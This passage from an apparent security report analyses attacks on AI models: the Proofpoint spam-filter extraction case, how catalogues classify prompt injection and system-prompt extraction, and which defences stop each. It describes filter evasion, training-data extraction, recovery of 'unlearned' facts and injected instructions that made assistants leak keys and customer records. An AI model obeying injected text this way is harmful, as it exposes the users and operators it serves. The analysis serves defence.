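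The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's public record of the flaw, says that Proofpoint put scores in email headers, lines of technical information that most readers never see. An attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model that produced them, and use the copy to write emails that would score well.

According to MITRE, the consultants noticed the scores in the headers and sent many emails through the system to collect more. They then trained a small neural network to predict one of the scores, "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. The network received each email as a bag of words, a representation that records which words appear but not their order.

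The consultants could query the copy as often as they liked without sending anything to Proofpoint, and they used it to find words that raised or lowered the predicted score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that also received good scores from the real system.

The attack has two stages. The attacker first trains a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model to closely match the original's scores on the collected emails. The attacker then looks for a malicious email that the copy scores highly and relies on the original scoring it highly too. The second stage fails wherever the copy is wrong, but the attacker can test a few promising emails on the real filter.

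#### How serious it was

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed the danger. The company said that the copied score was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine was not used to detect viruses or other malware. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy could soon be out of date. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10.

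MITRE describes the attack as bypassing the filter. If Proofpoint's account of the interim score is right, a good score may have helped an email get through but did not guarantee delivery. MITRE does not report how many of the test emails got through, so the evidence that the attack copied the score is much stronger than the evidence that it defeated the whole product.

The attack on Proofpoint depended on access to the filter's scores, and the company's remedies withhold them from attackers. An outsider could obtain scores by writing to addresses that did not exist, because some customers' mail servers returned those messages with the header attached. Proofpoint recommended checking that recipients exist before passing messages on, and said that customers could also remove the header without making the filter less effective. Separating instructions from data would not have stopped the attack,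 because a spam filter doesn't follow instructions in emails.

#### Why some accounts call it inversion

OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure uses Proof Pudding to illustrate inversion, and attributes the attack to "disclosed training data" that enabled "model extraction and inversion". (Model extraction means copying a model, not extracting text from it.) The vulnerability record refers only to scores. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the introduction to their code, Pearce and Landers (2019) describe stealing scored datasets to make "a copy-cat model for abuse". The scored emails became training data for the copy. Neither the record nor the introduction mentions recovering the emails that had trained Proofpoint's own model.

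"Model extraction" is therefore accurate, but "inversion" describes the attack only loosely. The attack fits Morris and colleagues' broad definition of inversion because the consultants looked for emails that would produce a high score. But that definition would also cover almost every adversarial input, including an image altered to fool a face recogniser. The consultants already knew what was in the emails they wrote, so the search revealed no hidden information about anyone.

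Other catalogues do not use the word "inversion" for Proof Pudding. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under adversarial examples. MITRE breaks it into five steps, including copying the model and using the copy to prepare inputs for the real one, and tags none of them as inversion. The National Vulnerability Database assigns it to "Incorrect Comparison", a category of ordinary software error that has little to do with the attack.

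### How three catalogues sort the attacks

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive systems such as spam filters from generative ones such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks mainly by the harm the attacker wants to cause. For generative AI, the harms are making a system unavailable, corrupting its results, compromising privacy and misusing it.

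Prompt injection appears under all four because it is a method that can serve any of these purposes. Prompt extraction and data extraction appear only under privacy because their names describe what the attacker obtains. Someone who gets a chatbot to ignore its operator's instructions and reveal its system prompt has therefore done both prompt injection and prompt extraction in NIST's terms. The index does not use the phrase "model inversion". Its nearest entry, reconstruction, appears only under predictive AI.

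OWASP, which ranks risks to applications, published the third edition of its list for language models on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection came first, as it had in both earlier editions, although there are relatively few recorded incidents. Invicti reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that defences keep the number of incidents down. That may be true, but the threat may also be smaller than the ranking suggests. The ranking therefore reflects what security practitioners worry about rather than how often attacks occur.

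SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that sensitive information disclosure ranks second and excessive agency, which concerns applications with too much freedom to act, ranks third. On the list, "hidden context exposure" replaces the 2025 edition's "system prompt leakage". The new name suggests a wider category, which makes sense because an application's hidden context can now include retrieved documents and saved memories as well as the operator's instructions.

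MITRE describes the separate techniques an attacker uses, so it can represent an attack as a chain of steps. Unlike OWASP, it gives jailbreaking its own entry. The next table shows the closest entry for each attack in the three catalogues.

| Attack | NIST, 2025 | OWASP, 2026 | MITRE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page instructs an assistant | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
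| A user persuades a chatbot to reveal its system prompt | Prompt extraction, prompt injection | Hidden context exposure, prompt injection | Extract LLM system prompt |
| An attacker infers a system prompt from ordinary answers | Prompt extraction | Hidden context exposure | Discover LLM system information |
| A prompt makes a chatbot output memorised text | Data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM data leakage |
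| An attacker reconstructs a classifier's training data from its scores | Reconstruction | None, since the list covers language models | Invert AI model |

MITRE's catalogue covers system prompts in two entries, which differ mainly in purpose. The entry on extraction describes the prompt as valuable intellectual property, while the entry on system information describes it as something an attacker can use to plan the next step. An attacker who wanted the prompt for both reasons would match both entries.

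MITRE's narrow definition of model inversion covers reconstructing training data from confidence scores, as in the 2015 attack on face recognisers, but excludes most methods for recovering prompts. Its entry on data leakage is much broader and includes sensitive information from training data, connected data sources and other users. Those three leaks would need different repairs. A company could fix a leak from a connected database by changing who can access it, but would have to retrain or replace a model that had memorised the same records.

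The catalogue also rates how well established each technique is. Direct prompt injection has the highest rating, "realized", indirect injection has the middle one, "demonstrated", and model inversion has the lowest, "feasible". These ratings fit the evidence in earlier sections, where most inversion experiments used open models or simulated apps, while prompts alone extracted text from commercial products.

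### Is extraction by prompt a kind of injection?

There is a good case for grouping these attacks with prompt injection. An attacker who extracts text with a prompt and an attacker who injects an instruction both send words to a model to get behaviour that its operator did not intend. MITRE's entry on extracting system prompts lists prompt injection as one method and finding the prompt in a configuration file as the other. Operators also have practical reasons to group the attacks. Both arrive through the same input box, the same logs record them, and the same filter may catch them. A security team that finds a hostile message may need to block the sender before it works out whether the secret came from the system prompt, a connected database or the model's weights.

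An attack that extracts a system prompt is often also a prompt injection. When an operator has told the model to keep its instructions private and a user's message overrides this, the user has taken authority that belonged to the operator. Both terms then apply, because the attack uses injection to extract the prompt.

Extracting memorised training text is different from prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues did it by giving open models five-token snippets of Wikipedia. The snippets weren't instructions, and the models had no system prompt, operator or other users whose authority an attacker could take. A definition that includes this as prompt injection has to drop the idea of authority and cover any input with an unwelcome result. It would then include accidental inputs, as OWASP's does, and would no longer explain why the café's hidden sentence is a problem when the customer's own request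 for a poem would not be.

The broad definition can also lead an operator to choose the wrong fix. A company that learns its system prompt was extracted might record the incident as prompt injection and train the model to refuse every request for its instructions. That would not stop an attacker who used output2prompt, which makes no such requests. Labelling every leak as inversion would be just as misleading, because hiding a model's probabilities would not have protected the key in Slack AI.

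Even under the broad definition, a competent team would investigate an attack's cause before choosing a repair, but it can investigate faster if its incident report records how the attacker influenced the model and where the information came from. Some attacks require both details. If an assistant follows a web page's instruction to recite a private letter that the model memorised, the instruction comes from the page and the letter comes from the model's weights. Teaching the assistant to ignore instructions on web pages would stop that page, but a user could still try to extract the letter by typing its opening words.

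## Defences and what each one prevents

A developer or operator can make a model's outputs less revealing, keep sensitive text out of its weights, train or filter the system to withhold certain replies, or store secrets where the model can't access them. Each approach works against only some attacks.

### Revealing less in the outputs

If a service returns only text and doesn't let users adjust logits, attackers can't directly read the next-token probabilities. Neither can developers, who use them to measure how confident a model is, or auditors, who use them to estimate how often it will produce a rare output.

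As a compromise, a provider can publish probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but this fails if users can still adjust logits. An attacker can raise any token's logit until the token enters the visible list, then read its probability. Even if users can't adjust logits, a short list helps an attacker who has the model's weights. In the SODA experiments, revealing one logit for each of 100 output tokens raised the recovery of very short prompts from 17% to 69%.

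Morris and colleagues tested three changes to sampling as defences for Llama-2 7B: varying the temperature, keeping only the k most likely tokens (top-k), and keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p (top-p). All three made prompts harder to recover, but they also changed the model's normal output. The inverse model did best at a temperature of 1 and worse at higher or lower temperatures. With top-k and top-p, it needed almost the whole list of probabilities to work well.

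The temperature result probably overstates the protection, because the inverse model was trained only on probabilities at the standard temperature. An attacker who knows the new temperature can reverse the change. In the three-word example from the first section, a temperature of 2 gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 and "car" 0.19. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.95, and multiplying this by the temperature gives 1.9, the original gap between their logits.

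If the service returns only randomly sampled text, an attacker can still estimate the probabilities by sending the same query many times and counting how often each reply appears. This is slow, because a token with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million draws, and much of the information about the prompt lies in such tokens. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only "foolproof" protection is to return only text, generated at a temperature of zero, so that repeated queries always get the same answer.

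That setting hides the probabilities, but the text still depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recovered the gist of system prompts by asking an app what it does and when it would be useful. The app would answer those questions at any temperature. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* measured how temperature affects recovery from text alone, both for its own method and for output2prompt.

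| Temperature | Latent-space method, BLEU | Latent-space method, exact | Output2prompt, BLEU | Output2prompt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 6.9% | 29.6 | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 34.8 | 7.0% | 29.1 | 5.9% |
| 2.0 | 30.1 | 4.6% | 24.5 | 4.0% |

Lowering the temperature did not protect the prompts. Raising it to 2 cut exact recovery by about a third, and recovery fell sharply only at higher temperatures, when the replies barely resembled normal ones. Random sampling changes the wording of a reply much more than its subject, and these recovery methods depend mainly on the subject.

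A high temperature makes long copies of training text rarer. In the earlier example, a model that gave each of 50 memorised tokens a probability of 0.99 reproduced the whole passage 61% of the time. If one other token has the remaining 0.01 at each step, a temperature of 2 lowers each correct token's probability to 0.91, and the whole passage appears in about 0.8% of replies. An attacker would then need about 120 attempts on average, so the higher temperature slows the attack but does little to prevent it.

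The latent-space paper also tested adding random noise inside the model. Noise in the first layer reduced prompt recovery more than varied sampling did, but at the setting the paper judged a reasonable balance, it also lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary output by about 8%. That is a large loss in quality to accept across all replies to protect a prompt that may contain nothing confidential. The paper calls its work on defences preliminary.

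None of these defences helps when a system passes activations between computers with different owners, since activations reveal far more than the final text does. OWASP lists homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, among its advanced techniques. This encryption could hide activations from the machines that handle them, but it is much slower than ordinary computation and doesn't protect the reply once the user has decrypted it.

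### Keeping text out of the weights

A model can't memorise text it never trained on. OWASP advises developers to remove or mask sensitive content before training. Developers can also delete repeated documents, since repetition makes memorisation more likely.

Both steps miss some text. A program that deletes identical documents leaves in a quotation that appears on thousands of different pages, such as Wayne Gretzky's remark. A program that searches for phone numbers and email addresses misses a paragraph that identifies somebody by their job, village and illness. Stricter rules catch more of these cases but also delete useful text, such as a hospital's public address.

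OWASP also suggests training on data that stays on many separate servers. Fewer people can then read the raw data, but the finished model may memorise just as much of it.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

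P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a particular record was in the training data. After studying the model, they can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1 and 73% sure if it is 1. If ε is 8, they could be up to 99.97% sure, so the guarantee barely limits what they can infer about membership.

The same ε of 8 can still prevent extraction. Suppose one training record contains a secret nine-digit number. A model trained without that record would guess the number once in a billion attempts. Training on the record can multiply this probability by at most e^8, or about 3,000, to three in a million. If the number appears in two records, the factor applies twice and the limit rises to about 0.9%. With three records the limit exceeds 100%, so differential privacy guarantees no protection against extraction unless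 the duplicates are removed before training.

Developers usually train language models this way with DP-SGD. At each step, it limits how much any one example can adjust the model, then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. Its guarantee adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality, so the limits above would be slightly looser.

The noise that hides individual records makes the model worse. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method also can't repair a model that has already leaked. A developer would have to retrain it.

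Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns, such as the link between genes and doses that the 2014 warfarin attack mostly exploited. It also doesn't protect a hidden prompt, because the model receives the prompt after training. The latent-space paper describes differential privacy as a common way to stop models memorising prompts, but it would protect only prompts that a company reuses as training data.

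#### Unlearning

When a developer finds after release that a model leaks training data, the surest remedy is to retrain it without the leaked text. This costs too much for most large models, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether adversarial prompts could recover facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. The team used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can only have learned about them from the collection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors, then used several methods to make it forget two of them (40 answers).

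The first test used ordinary questions to calculate forget quality, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model never trained on the two authors. Another language model then rewrote each question in eight adversarial styles and revised the attempts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

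| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Judged recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 87.5% |
| NPO | Makes the old answers less likely than in a reference model | 0.92 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Does the same with a simpler formula | 1.00 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.92 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the activations that the facts produce | 0.77 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect score on ordinary questions, yet its recovery rate was only 13 percentage points below the untreated model's. Among prompt styles, multiple-choice versions recovered the least, at 45% to 70%, while text-completion prompts succeeded 95% of the time against RMU's model.

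These rates probably overstate how many facts survived, because the judge accepted some wrong answers. For example, one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the judge gave a score of 0.74 to the SimNPO model's reply that they were an architect and a journalist. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. The judge's scores closely followed the number of words each reply shared with the right answer, which is weak evidence of accuracy because the wrong answer about the parents also shares most of its words with the right one.

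Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example is a prompt that recovered Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that never trained on the authors, so readers can't subtract the correct guesses. Other replies are much stronger evidence. For example, the NPO model reproduced one 27-word answer exactly, including the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology.

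The team also asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and only 3% of replies passed the threshold. They scored these replies by shared words instead of with the judge, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. The study covers one small model and two invented people, and doesn't show how the methods would perform on a real person whose details appear in many documents.

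Shone and Dunlap (2026), two Anthropic researchers, found similar problems by examining models' internals instead of using prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they studied public models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the tests. Some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters A to D and compared the probability of each answer's text. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

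In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the right answers back to first place. According to the same report, some methods had in effect added a switch that disrupts the model's calculations whenever it processes text about cybersecurity. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. This test has a better baseline than the TOFU study, because a model that knew nothing would rank the right answer first only about a quarter of the time. The test requires access to the model's weights, so it matters most for models that anyone can download.

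*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by examining the logits of relevant tokens. One unlearning method it tested had only made the model more likely to answer that it didn't know. Hiding logits would block this attack, so a service that relies on unlearning has an extra reason to return only text.

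Indirect questions can also recover a fact when direct ones fail. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning were often more effective. For example, a model that no longer outputs a person's birthplace might still output the currency used in their home town. Developers who test only direct questions will miss such leaks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark yet uses attackers who have the model's weights and adapt to the unlearning method.

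#### Using inversion to choose what to unlearn

Most unlearning methods need a copy of the text the model should forget, but a company that downloads somebody else's model rarely has its training data. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed using inversion to generate a substitute for that data. They train an inverse model to reconstruct text from the target model's next-token probabilities. They then take sentences that might contain private data, replace the names, numbers and addresses with random ones, and run them through the target. The inverse model turns the resulting probabilities back into text, which should reflect what the target has memorised. Another language model marks the private details in that text.

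The final step trains a small set of added weights to minimise

J = α · L_gen − β · L_priv

Here L_gen is the average prediction error on ordinary tokens and L_priv is the average error on private ones. The minus sign means training makes the model worse at predicting private details while keeping it good at everything else. The weights α and β were both 1 in the main tests.

To test the method, the team added 500 personal records to a general body of text, repeated each one 10 to 100 times, and trained three versions of Pythia on the combined text. The table shows results for the largest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

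| Pythia-1.4B | Reproduced exactly | Records with any private detail exposed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 21.4% | 32.2% | 7.02 |
| Unlearning with the real records | 0% | 2.0% | 7.13 |
| Unlearning with the substitutes | 0% | 3.0% | 7.23 |

The substitutes worked almost as well as the real records, and about 100 of them were enough to remove most of the leakage. It was essential to target only the private tokens. When the team instead made a smaller Pythia model worse at predicting whole passages, until it leaked as little as it did with the targeted method, its perplexity rose from under 9 to more than 40,000 and it could no longer produce coherent text.

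The method depends on the training data more than its name suggests. The sentences with swapped details came from the same templates as the injected records, and the published algorithm takes a training corpus as an input. A company that knew only that a model might leak addresses would have to guess how they appeared in the training data. The heavy repetition also made the injected records easier to memorise than most private data would be, and removing duplicates before training would have deleted nearly all the copies.

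Zhou and colleagues measured leakage by giving the model the beginning of each record and sampling continuations. They did not use adversarial prompts or try to restore the facts with further training. According to the Chinese report on the Anthropic study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained other unlearned models in a 2024 experiment. They trained the models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. Until somebody runs a similar test on this method, a score of zero shows only that ordinary prompts no longer retrieve the facts.

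### Refusals and filters

Refusal training is the main protection against harmful outputs, and it can also stop ordinary prompts from retrieving memorised text. But fine-tuning can make that text retrievable again, and investigator models can find prompts that get past the refusals. Training a model to refuse more broadly will also block harmless requests, such as one for a poem long out of copyright.

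An instruction in the system prompt is a simpler way to get refusals. OWASP says that telling a model not to return certain types of data can help, but warns that the model may not follow the instruction and that attackers can bypass it.

#### Filters on the output

An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before the user receives it. It can protect training text by comparing the reply with an index of protected works and blocking any long run of matching words. It can also protect a system prompt by comparing the reply with the prompt. Unlike refusal training, the check doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

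The filter needs a copy of everything it protects, and what it blocks depends on how it defines a match. If it blocks any run of 50 matching tokens, a reply that changes one token in every 40 will pass, although 97.5% of it is copied. More than half of the passages that OLMo 2 32B reproduced to within five edits were not exact copies, so an exact filter would miss them. Looser rules catch more copying, but they also block legitimate quotations. In the book study, refusals and filters slowed the researchers down, but three of the four models usually kept supplying the next passage.

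A filter can itself reveal information. If an attacker pastes in a passage, asks the model to repeat it and gets an error, they learn that the passage is probably on the protected list. Comparing outputs with the system prompt also cannot catch an app describing its purpose in its own words, and output2prompt needs only such descriptions.

#### Filters on the input

Search methods such as GCG often produce unreadable strings, and an input filter can look for them by calculating how improbable the user's message is as ordinary text. A common measure is the message's perplexity,

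exp(−average of log p(each token | the tokens before it))

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. A string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000, so a filter can easily spot it on its own. But if an attacker adds 20 such tokens to 180 ordinary ones with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 35. The filter therefore has to check short stretches of text separately, which causes more false alarms from product codes, chemical names and typing errors.

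Attackers can also avoid unreadable strings. An input filter in effect sets a minimum for p(x), so an attacker who knows about it can limit the search to prompts that pass. In the three-prompt example from the first section, a filter might block the rare prompt C but let A through, and five attempts with A produce the target output at least once 67% of the time.

A filter for improbable text makes one family of attacks harder, but it doesn't stop fluent requests or ordinary questions asked for a dishonest reason. Researchers have already used such prompts. BayesPrompt and the investigators from Li and colleagues are designed to produce readable prompts, the adversarial questions in the TOFU study were mostly plain English, and the divergence attack on ChatGPT used a short, grammatical request.

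When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly ordinary messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, only about one in 100 flagged messages will be an attack, and an operator who blocks them all will mostly block ordinary customers.

### Keeping secrets and permissions outside the model

A password in a system prompt is safe only if no message can make the model reveal it. Operators can instead store passwords and access keys in ordinary software. The model outputs a request for an action, such as looking up a booking, and the software checks whether the user is allowed to do it before using the key. Because the model never receives the key, attackers can't extract it by prompting the model or analysing its outputs.

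OWASP recommends least privilege, which means giving each user or process access only to the data it needs. In Zenity's test, the customer service agent could read every customer's account, and a stranger's email made it send them all. If the software had given the agent only the email sender's own record, the same instruction would have exposed one record at most. This limit would hold even if the model followed every instruction in the email, whereas refusals and filters only make a leak less likely.

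Access checks have to cover everything the application can reach. MathGPT leaked its key because it ran model-written code on the server that stored the key. Running that code in a separate environment without access to keys would have prevented the leak.

Correct permissions can also fail to stop an injection. The Slack AI victim was allowed to read the access key they asked for, but the injected instruction made Slack AI put the key in a link to an outside server. Stopping that attack would have required a rule about where information may go, such as blocking links to unknown sites. Similarly, a company can guard against false bank details in an email by requiring staff to check every new account number against the supplier's record before they pay.

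These measures take engineering work and make an assistant less convenient. For example, an agent that must ask for approval before sending an email saves less time than one that acts alone. The measures also can't hide the part of the system prompt that shapes the app's behaviour, since the model must receive it and every reply reflects it.

### Matching defences to attacks

The matrix considers each defence on its own, against an attacker who knows that it is in place.

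| Defence | Hidden prompts | Training text | Harmful outputs | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only text, with no logit adjustment | Stops direct reading of probabilities, but not recovery from replies | Blocks methods that read logits | Little effect | No effect |
| High temperature or noise inside the model | Lowers recovery at a cost in quality | High temperature makes long exact copies rarer | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
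| Remove duplicates and personal data before training | No effect | Prevents memorisation of whatever the developer removes | Helps only if the developer also removes dangerous material | No effect |
| Differential privacy | No effect | Limits what any one record can reveal | No effect | No effect |
| Unlearning | No effect | Often hides text that other prompts can recover | Often hides dangerous knowledge in the same way | No effect |
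| Refusal training | Blocks many direct requests, but not inference from ordinary answers | Hides text from ordinary prompts | Blocks most plain requests, but not all jailbreaks | Helps only if training covers instructions in outside text |
| Output filter for known text | Catches close copies of the prompt | Catches close copies of listed works | Catches only listed material | Can catch a listed secret as it leaves |
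| Input filter for improbable strings | Misses ordinary questions | Misses readable prompts | Catches unreadable strings, but not fluent jailbreaks | Catches unreadable strings if it also checks outside text |
| Secrets and access checks outside the model | Protects anything the operator leaves out of the prompt | No effect on memorised text | Limits what the application can do, but not what it writes | Limits the damage, even when the model follows the instruction |
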